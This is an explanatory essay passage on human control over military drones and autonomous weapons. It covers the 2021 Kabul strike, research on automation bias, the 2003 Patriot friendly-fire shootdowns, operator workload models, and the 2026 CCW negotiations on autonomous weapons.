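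General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), described the day at a press briefing, published as CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). Up to six Reaper drones were watching a compound that the Americans linked to the Islamic State group. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived, and its occupants collected a bag. The drones followed the car for eight hours as it picked up and dropped off passengers and stopped at offices. In the afternoon, several men loaded it with items that observers took for explosives. At 4:51 p.m. it reached a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and two minutes later a missile hit it.

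The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for the aid organisation Nutrition and Education International. He died with nine others, seven of them children. The youngest, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), was a two-year-old called Hayat.

The people who carried out the strike could see the target, had a working link, and chose when to fire, which is much of what the planners in Zaporizhzhia gave up. They had also set the missile to explode inside the car to protect bystanders. McKenzie insisted that it was "not a rushed strike", but he also said that they had lacked the time to study the driver's routine for longer.

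The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) draws on interviews with 29 people, 22 of whom were directly involved in the strike. It found that those involved believed the car was a threat, and it blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. One example of this bias was the bag, which was a computer bag like one attackers had used at the airport three days earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*.

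A calculation with invented numbers shows how watching for longer can make people more confident without making them better informed. Suppose the odds that the driver is an attacker are 1 to 20 at first, a probability of about 5%. During the day he does five things, such as collecting a bag or loading containers. Each time, the observers assume that an attacker would be twice as likely as an aid worker to do this. The odds then double five times:

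*(1 / 20) · 2⁵ = 32 / 20*

That is a probability of about 62%. But if an aid worker would be just as likely to do each of these things, the odds should stay at 1 to 20. The observers would then have learned nothing about who he was from eight hours of video, but would have come to think that an attack was more likely than not.

They also missed evidence that should have changed their minds. The unit that carried out the strike reported two adult men at the scene, but a careful review later found signs of a child in video from two minutes before the strike. The teams operating the drones could pass on additional context only through a secure chat. Observers took the larger-than-expected explosion as a sign of explosives in the car, but the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

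People were therefore in the loop throughout, and the strike still failed to track the most important reason against it, that the driver was an aid worker at home with children. The case shows that human presence is not enough for meaningful human control. It doesn't show how often people make such mistakes, because it became famous for going wrong. Nor does it show that software would have done better, since software trained to look for suspicious behaviour might have misread the same bag.

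Of the four displays, the one about people and relationships might have helped most. One of the car's stops was a compound that McKenzie said "we now know" included an office of the aid organisation. If the office had been in a database and somebody had looked it up, the containers might have seemed ordinary. The bars could have made things worse by showing a large risk to the troops at the airport, and a commander who shared the crew's belief would probably have confirmed it. According to CBS News, the investigators recommended a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation. This is sensible because it gives somebody a reason to look for innocent explanations before the strike.

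McKenzie accepted full responsibility, and the Inspector General found no violation of law. In December, two senior commanders who had reviewed the findings made no recommendations about accountability (Hadley, 2021, *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*). Steven Kwon, the head of Ahmadi's organisation, asked how there could have been a mistake if nobody had acted wrongly (Dawn, *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10*). Reasonable people may have made a terrible mistake under pressure, or some of them may have been negligent and the armed forces excused them. Outsiders can't tell which is true because the full report is classified. Either way, relatives can be left without anyone to blame even when no autonomous machine was involved.

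### The harms of being watched

Surveillance can hurt people even when nobody fires. The ICRC warns that fear of drones that stay overhead can disrupt daily life. People may stop moving around freely or leave their homes, and children may stay away from school. Enemark adds that because drones are associated with violence, they can frighten even people who need their help. A peacekeeping mission that flies drones over a village to protect it may therefore make the villagers feel less safe.

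Flying the drone higher may frighten the villagers less, but they are still being watched. In the utility score, *p* rises from −2 to 0 when the drone flies high, because the villagers are less likely to be upset. The score would be no lower if the drone secretly filmed every courtyard in the village. A formula that counts only how people feel about the mission therefore gives a better score when the surveillance is hidden from them. Most people would think that a man who secretly films his neighbours at home wrongs them even if they never find out, and secret filming by a drone seems to wrong the villagers in a similar way.

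The complaint is not always decisive. If insurgents are planting bombs on the road to the village, some villagers may want the drone overhead. Their need for protection could justify filming the road at night, but it would not justify filming their bedrooms or keeping the footage for ten years. The mission would have to limit where and when the drone films, how much detail it records and who may see the results. It could also ask the villagers for consent, though they may find it hard to refuse armed soldiers.

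Greater human control over the camera does not solve this problem and can make it worse. A soldier who watches a family closely all day learns more about them than software that detects only vehicles and deletes everything else. The display of people and relationships has the same problem because it needs names, photographs and details of daily life. Those details might have saved Ahmadi, but an army that collected them about everyone in Kabul would have known a lot about people it had no reason to suspect. One compromise would be to blur faces and keep personal records closed until somebody is considering using force.

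Information that soldiers gather for one purpose can also be used later for another. The fictional mission is supposed to support law enforcement by a government that is one side in the conflict. Pictures that the patrol took to protect a village might help the police find someone who organised a peaceful protest. If a drone looking for insurgents films families walking through a valley at night, border guards might use the film to stop them from fleeing. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the surveillance and data collection associated with decision support raise questions under human rights law, which debates about autonomous weapons have largely neglected in favour of IHL.

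Labels may cause more trouble than pictures when they pass from one organisation to another. An operator may choose "enemy troops, no threat" in a few seconds, knowing that the image is poor and that a colleague can correct the label. A police officer who finds the same words in a database two years later can't see the image or how unsure the operator was. The person labelled may never learn about the label, and so can't dispute it. Tracing is also likely to fail, because the operator did not know that the police would use the label and the officer does not know how the operator chose it. A mission could reduce the risk by storing each label with its image and degree of certainty, deleting these records after a fixed period, and requiring a named officer to approve any transfer to the police or border guards.

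## Limits of attention, trust and time

A mission can store each label with its image and delete both after a fixed period, but somebody still has to notice when a label is wrong. Every arrangement that keeps a person in or on the loop depends on this. Psychologists studied how people supervise machines long before drones carried neural networks, and they describe four common difficulties:

- *Automation bias*, or following a machine too readily, can make people act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alert.
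- *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.
- *Loss of vigilance* sets in when someone watches a system for a long time and nothing happens.
- *Loss of situation awareness* affects people who must suddenly take over. *FleetScape* (2026), which deals with displays for supervising drones, divides this awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

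Rejecting good advice from a machine can be as deadly as following bad advice. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. As Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) recount in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

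### Experiments with wrong advice

The largest experiment on automation bias in military decisions dates from 2022, when few people had used an AI chatbot. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's by its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each participant had ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, participants then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

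Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

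But a changed answer isn't always a sign of bias. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to anyone who seemed to know more. Those who got every practice round right changed 18% of their answers after an algorithm's advice, while those who got none right changed over 25%.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the algorithm's advice against a guide. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores, age and other differences. Without adjustment, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of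 all the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, and civilians in 9.0%.

Cadets and civilians appeared about equally likely to reject good advice, at 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds, but these figures are hard to trust. The analysis counted people as rejecting correct advice if they did not change their answer after receiving it, and it covers about as many rounds as one would expect if it included all the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice. It therefore seems to include people whose first answer was already right. The experiment is better evidence about following bad advice than about rejecting good advice.

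Participants in another experiment were much easier to mislead. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online played a simulation of drone warfare. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which it had carried. A robot that had told them it could make mistakes agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they then decided whether to fire a missile.

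When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% of the time online. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. They were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that even a simulated killing made them more careful.

The experiments' results probably differ partly because the cadets could check the advice, whereas the symbol had disappeared by the time the robot spoke. People who can't check anything must choose between trusting their own memory and trusting the advice. On the peacekeeping patrol, a soldier who can enlarge the picture and look for a shovel's blade is in a better position than one who sees only the word "rifle". Neither experiment involved experienced operators or real danger, so the percentages do not predict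 how often drone crews would follow bad advice.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that people relied more on a machine when they had less time. In the experiment, 129 people saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether both pictures showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, which was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. The system's help improved their accuracy most when they had only 2 seconds to look. But when the system was wrong, their accuracy fell at every viewing time, and on average people with the system's help did worse than the system alone. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, showed the same pattern, but the result was not statistically significant.

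The comparison with the system alone is a bigger problem for the view that a person should approve each strike. The participants let some of the system's errors through and must also have overruled it when it was right. In the expected-harm formula, such a reviewer catches few wrong proposals and adds to the harm from reviewing by blocking correct ones.

### Boredom and the sudden need to act

In these experiments people made one decision after another, whereas a supervisor on the loop may have nothing to decide for hours. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) quotes an American general who in 2004 described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by 2017 worked with the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years. He considers it unrealistic to expect people who monitor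 automated systems to remain vigilant.

More accurate software can be harder to supervise. If it makes one mistake in 1,000 alerts and an operator sees 50 alerts a day, the operator will encounter a mistake about once every 20 working days. The other 999 alerts need the same careful examination, even though the effort will come to seem wasted. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, reported that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

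When something goes wrong, the operator has to work out what the machine has been doing before deciding what to do. Hawley says there is considerable evidence that people who have been out of the loop notice problems later and take longer to respond. They may also lose basic skills, a known problem among pilots who rely too much on automated flight. This gives some support to Vallor's argument about deskilling, though directly only for the skill of handling a machine and not for moral judgement.

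### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failure of supervised automation in war involved the Patriot missile system and is more than twenty years old. A Patriot battery uses radar to find incoming missiles and aircraft, and fires missiles at them. Hawley traces its automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it, to Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft and its software can more easily misidentify objects.

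On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence system misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot's crew followed the system's recommendation and fired in self-defence, killing both people on board the jet, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

Commanders then had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before anything fired. Under this procedure, a Patriot shot down an American F-18. According to Hawley's reconstruction, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile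 to intercept, its missile hit the F-18 and killed the pilot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortcomings in the Patriot's performance. The equipment for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

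That trust was misplaced even though mistakes were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots were defending. The Patriots wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 missions. But they fired on only 11 targets in total, so two of the 11, or 18%, were friendly. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this rate unacceptable. Although the system almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, crews could not assume that an alarm was almost certainly real, because there were so many more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles.

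Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he has some interest in showing that he was right, but the board made the same criticisms of the procedure and training. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, since the Patriots intercepted eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. The automation did the job it was designed for, but it failed when there were also aircraft in the sky.

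An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he could have aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair hindsight, since the crews had followed their training. The recommendation resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. Because it came from an inquiry with access to the technical details, it suggests that a slow investigation does not always protect the operator from blame.

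No case from 2026 is nearly as well documented. An American F-16 crashed on 4 December after what the US military called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", as Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. Friendly fire had also brought down three F-15s early in the war with Iran. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* draws a connection to AI, but the military has not said that automation contributed to the loss of the F-16, and its investigation is still open.

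### Seconds per target in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published accounts from anonymous intelligence officers who said that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender proposed. The Israeli military rejected the reports. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

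Kahn and colleagues, who cite a later article in *The Washington Post*, think the reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders had decided to require. Nobody has published records showing how long officers spent on each file, so outsiders can't determine whether the reports were correct.

Responsibility would fall differently under the two explanations, though both could be true. If officers had 20 seconds, whoever set the pace denied them the chance to control the attack. If commanders knowingly accepted a certain error rate, the resulting deaths followed from a policy, and an officer who applied it faithfully was not showing automation bias.

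Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) note in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that even the American delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons has accepted that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little or no judgement. But the time spent is an imperfect measure of judgement. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm a target that two other analysts have studied for a week, while the crews in Kabul watched a man for eight hours without recognising that he was innocent.

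### How many drones one person can supervise

Under American civil rules, one person needs a waiver to fly more than one small drone at a time, according to *GURU* (2026). Armies want to use much larger numbers. In one programme, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. If each robot needed 15 seconds of attention, one person would take over an hour to check them all once.

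Researchers call the number of robots one person can handle the *fan-out*. It depends on how long a robot can work alone compared with how long it takes to serve it, as *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) explains. If a drone can be left alone for a time *T* and then needs attention for a time *A*, one person can serve at most

*N = T / A + 1*

If each drone can work alone for 60 seconds (*T*) and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention (*A*), the number of drones one operator can handle (*N*) is 60/15 + 1 = 5. While one drone works alone for a minute, the operator attends to the other four for 15 seconds each and then returns to the first.

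Five drones is an upper limit rather than a recommended number, because the operator is busy every second and can keep up only if the drones need attention in perfect turn. If all five need it at once, the last waits a full minute. Suppose each has found a possible target that will be out of reach in 20 seconds, which is enough time for the operator to finish only one decision. If the drones need approval to attack, the other four targets escape. If the operator has only a veto, four attacks go ahead without anyone having reviewed them.

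Requests can pile up even when nothing unusual is happening. The table uses a standard queueing model in which a drone works alone for an average of 60 seconds and then needs attention for an average of 15 seconds, with both times varying randomly.

| Drones per person | Requests that find the operator busy | Average wait before the operator responds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 3 seconds |
| 3 | 38% | 7 seconds |
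| 4 | 55% | 12 seconds |
| 5 | 69% | 19 seconds |

One person can supervise even fewer drones when the task requires moral judgement. Fifteen seconds may be enough to change a route, but deciding whether people beside a truck are soldiers could easily take a minute. With *A* = 60 seconds, *N* is 2. With *A* = 120 seconds, it is 1.5, so one person can supervise only one drone. Even at 15 seconds each, the five drone wingmen per fighter pilot that the US Air Force has envisaged would take all of the pilot's attention, leaving none for flying the jet. About six drones flew in the Zaporizhzhia attack, and on these figures one person could not have kept up with all of them, even over a perfect link.

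The formula also assumes that an operator can switch between drones instantly. If it takes 10 seconds to recall what a drone was doing, *A* rises from 15 to 25 seconds and the maximum falls from five drones to three. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested a related difficulty, changes in the number of drones to watch. Its 34 participants watched seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones and had to name the colour of the one drone that disappeared in each clip. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight or more drones from one clip to the next, but small changes made little difference. Hunt and colleagues say there is no universal limit on swarm size because it depends on the task and the display. Participants only had to keep watch, so the study provides little evidence about how well operators judge targets.

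### Jamming and delay

An operator who notices a problem must still have time to act on it. Suppose a drone is 10 seconds from its target when a child runs into view. The picture takes 1 second to reach the operator, who needs 5 seconds to notice the child and decide. The order takes 1 second to travel back, and the drone needs 2 seconds to turn away. The total is 9 seconds, so the child survives. If the signal takes 2 seconds each way, the total is 11 seconds and the order comes too late. The operator therefore loses the ability to intervene some time before impact, though the picture may stay clear until the end.

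Jamming can remove the operator's power to intervene altogether. If the link keeps dropping and returning, people may have moved by the time the operator reconnects, and the operator has to work out again what is going on. *GURU* describes DARPA trials in which one commander supervised several aircraft, at times without communications or satellite navigation. The trials show that the aircraft could carry on without the commander, but during those periods the commander could influence them only through instructions given beforehand.

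### How well the remedies work

The evidence for *training* is the most encouraging, but it is indirect. The West Point cadets, who learn about both AI and warfare, followed bad advice less than half as often as civilians did. They also differ from civilians in other ways, such as how the academy selects them, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that training made the difference. The results from the nine countries suggest that a short introduction to AI could backfire if it makes wary people confident without teaching them where the software fails.

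The Patriot's history supports training with difficult cases. Before 2003, crews practised with drills that the Army's inquiry criticised as rote. Trainees now see situations like the two shootdowns and learn to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script, and that training had not become much longer. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

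*Forced pauses* are meant to make people think before they accept advice, but they help only if people have something to check during the pause and know what happens when it ends. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures reduced excessive trust in AI, although the participants were planning healthy meals. They suggest requiring time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing advice only on request. Making people answer first is not enough, since participants in all of the experiments on aircraft, drones and faces did so and many still followed wrong advice. The standby order for Patriot launchers, also a kind of pause, failed because the officer at headquarters did not realise or remember what ending it would do.

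*An independent second check* can reduce the number of wrongful strikes that go unnoticed. If two reviewers each miss 40% of wrongful strikes and judge independently, they will both miss only 16%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and nearly always agrees, the figure stays close to 40%. Two people who look at the same faulty record are not independent either. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force took over the decision to fire. There were no more Patriot launches during the war, but Hawley notes that this procedure is often too slow against ballistic missiles, and that luckily no more came. It is impossible to tell from this episode whether the check was good at separating friend from enemy.

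Assigning fewer drones to each person would reduce waiting, as the queue model shows, and leave more time for each decision. This is a sensible precaution, though no experiment described here has measured how the number of drones affects moral judgements under fire. Armies have a financial reason to resist it, because part of the appeal of swarms is that they replace trained crews.

*Displays of uncertainty* have been recommended far more often than tested. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review from 2026, found only three studies of how AI systems communicate certainty, with an average of 151 participants. In the aircraft experiment, cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets were using information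 that should matter, but the advice was right equally often under both descriptions, so a false assurance would have misled them more than the civilians.

Operators also need an agreed way to interpret the probabilities that software gives them. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* raises the question of what a soldier should make of a "59% chance of attack". There is still a 41% chance that no attack is coming, and software can't determine whether those odds justify shooting. If commanders don't set a threshold beforehand, each operator will choose one under pressure. Kahn and colleagues warn that poor explanations of the software's output can increase misplaced trust among people who know little about AI. They cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti in support of designs that make people verify the output for themselves.

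Any remedy that makes people more suspicious may also lead them to reject good advice. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, concludes that trust drops quickly after failures and recovers slowly. A crew that has just seen its software mistake a bus for a troop carrier may then ignore a correct warning about a missile.

Some precautions work no matter how tired or trusting the operator is. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and better equipment for identifying them. The peacekeeping patrol could mark the fields where farmers work each morning and forbid its soldiers to fire there based only on a label. A soldier who believed the label "rifle" would still have to wait for another sign of danger, such as a shot.

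## Human control in the rules that states negotiate

An army can forbid its own soldiers to fire on the basis of a label alone, but it can't impose that rule on its enemies. For more than a decade, governments have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. On 4 September 2026, the states' experts nevertheless adopted a non-binding set of "elements" for a possible agreement, which call for "control and human judgement" over these weapons. The drafts behind them omitted the word "meaningful", which the campaign group Article 36 had proposed in 2013.

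### The American standard

The United States had its own standard before the talks began. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits autonomous weapons, though senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use. It classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, rather than by how advanced the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

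The United States prefers "judgment" because "control" suggests that somebody steers or supervises the weapon. In its view, people exercise judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. For example, a crew that sets a ship's gun to automatic on the open sea has judged that anything approaching at a certain speed will be a missile, even though nobody controls the individual shots. The United States also objects that "human judgment and control" is a new term that IHL does not require, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

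Treaties on international humanitarian law (IHL) don't contain the phrase "meaningful human control". Denmark said much the same in the talks, but added that complying with IHL always requires some human involvement, so the missing phrase is weak evidence that the law doesn't require human control. A bigger problem with the American standard is that the Pentagon decides what is "appropriate" and sets no minimum. An officer who released drones over a whole district for a day could claim to have met the standard, and an outsider could hardly prove otherwise.

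In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest revision. Sari (2026), a legal scholar, cites the same version in a paper on target selection. A defence secretary can rewrite a directive without asking Congress, which could prevent this only by passing a law. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) is an attempt at such a law, but in June it had only just been introduced as a bill.

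### Three texts in nine months

In 2023 the CCW's members asked a group of governmental experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected proposals in a "rolling text" that he revised between meetings. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed for autonomous weapons to comply with international law. A draft report followed in July 2026 and the final report in September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also lists a rolling text of 5 June and a revised draft of 3 September.

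| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Use prohibited | Prohibition deleted |
| Predictability | People should understand what the weapon can and can't do | The weapon should also be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | People should be able to understand its use and anticipated effects |
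| Time and place | Limits on duration and area | Limits on duration and area | Apparently kept |
| Number of attacks the weapon may make by itself | Limited | Limited | Limit deleted |
| Types of target | Military objects only | Restriction deleted | Apparently not restored |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States must refrain, with narrow exceptions | Kept | Deleted |
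| Accountability | Stays with people and states, which must investigate incidents | Kept | Kept, with a shorter clause on investigations |

Most of the deletions came in the last week. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, compares the final report with the June text and finds that the experts also removed a clause requiring states to review modified weapons. The article lists as deleted another clause, which barred weapons from materially changing their targets or mission without human approval. But hours before the adoption, Türkiye was still explaining how it read a paragraph on mission parameters, so the clause either was removed that evening or survived in a weaker form. Israel had proposed forbidding only changes that would violate IHL.

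The most serious loss is the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. The United States argued that it duplicated another clause, which allows the use of autonomous weapons only in accordance with IHL. Israel argued that IHL requires users to make a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available, but doesn't require them to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. These objections conflict, because if Israel is right about the law, the ban added a requirement that the other clause didn't contain. And if the ban only repeated the law, keeping it would have placed no new limits on an army that obeys the law. Austria said it could not understand the objections, since the ban had long been in the text and nobody had challenged it.

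The words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" had not appeared in the December text. Russia, India and Israel complained that some of these terms were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, including one of "traceability" as the ability to record, preserve and reconstruct a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions. Türkiye objected that nobody can expect absolute predictability from a system that learns, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that.

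In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, the British delegate explains that engineers use "traceability" to mean reconstructing how a system arrived at its output. Tracing, by contrast, means finding the person responsible. In practice, traceability records help investigators find out whether anyone was reckless. The final report therefore keeps people accountable but drops a measure that would have helped to prove what they did. It also keeps only part of the duty to investigate. The chair had shortened that clause on 3 September to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to a United Nations transcript of that day.

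### Whose control

In the final week, the chair changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", so "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". In a statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for "human" to cover both nouns.

A year earlier, Pakistan had explained human judgement as deciding questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. It described human control as the ability to act on those decisions, for example by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. In the debate recorded in a United Nations transcript, Pakistan warned that the word "control" alone could suggest that a machine might control itself. Finland soon used the word in that sense, saying that every weapon has a point after which people can no longer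 call off the attack, but that an autonomous weapon could still abort through its own "self-control".

Among the supporters of the new order, Israel thought that "human judgment and control", as a single concept, invited people to read it as continuous supervision. Britain argued that armed forces control weapons through many procedures and technical measures, of which direct human control is only one. On this view, humans must still make the judgements that those measures carry out.

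Hardly anyone in the debate demanded continuous supervision. The ICRC said that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack. Norway and Pakistan also accepted indirect control. Before the adoption, Türkiye put on record that the report should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control", a point that many supporters of stricter rules already accept. In the same statement, recorded in a United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye also said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

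The main disagreement is over what people must still be able to do after launch. Ireland proposed that they should remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway read the proposal more narrowly, as requiring that people be able to act on a fresh judgement at any point where the law requires one.

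Suppose a commander has good information and sends an autonomous drone towards an enemy convoy two hours away. After an hour, the convoy stops beside a crowded market. The commander has complied if the law requires only care before launch, but a lasting capacity to act would also require a link to the drone, or a drone that can recognise the market and turn back. Pakistan drew this distinction by describing care as a standard of conduct and capacity as an ability to act. Norway's reading seems right for long flights, because IHL requires constant care to spare civilians and circumstances can change on the way. It would require little of a ship's gun crew, who would get no new information in the few seconds available.

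### What the ICRC and governments want

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in late August, days before the experts adopted the final report, endorsed the July draft as a basis for a treaty and urged states to keep its ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects. It also proposed two additions:

- *A ban on targeting people.* States could not develop or use autonomous weapons that the presence or contact of a person triggers, or whose target profile represents people.
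- *A restriction on objects.* Users could direct autonomous weapons only at military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk to civilians, the wounded or soldiers who are surrendering. It adds that police forces, armed groups and criminals might obtain such weapons. For the second proposal, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to normal service. The bus is a lawful target only while it carries the soldiers, but its shape doesn't change. The restriction would prevent armies from using autonomous weapons against a warehouse that the enemy has filled with ammunition, for example, but they could still attack it with weapons under direct human control.

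The ICRC cites the December text as an earlier source of this restriction. That text referred to "military objects" without the words "by nature", so it might have allowed an attack on the bus while the bus carried soldiers.

Support for a treaty has grown. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate based on the rolling text. A year later the number was over 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. In November the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, which is a looser test than readiness to negotiate on a particular text.

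The United States and Russia hold that existing law is enough. Washington prefers voluntary norms to new prohibitions. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. In the same speech, Russia called human control an important means of complying with IHL and said that each state should choose what form that control takes. By then, Ukraine was accusing Russia of testing drones that no human controlled in flight.

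Both governments are right that IHL already applies to autonomous weapons, and even their critics agree. But states disagree about what the law requires for anticipating a weapon's effects, and the answer determines which weapons they may use. A treaty could settle this disagreement, though it would still depend on its members' good faith, and the countries most likely to use these weapons might not join.

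### The Review Conference of November 2026

The final report left the next step to the CCW's review conference, which meets every few years. Austria, which wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty, warned beforehand that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining differences. It led the campaign for a binding protocol together with Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

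On 21 November the conference decided that the experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate for treaty negotiations. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the decision a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

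The new mandate goes further than the one from 2023 because it requires the experts to produce an instrument, not only elements of one. But governments that oppose a treaty can still use the consensus rule to block a binding text at the end of 2028, just as they did in 2026. Until then, armies can keep developing and using these weapons under existing rules.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike under the new wording

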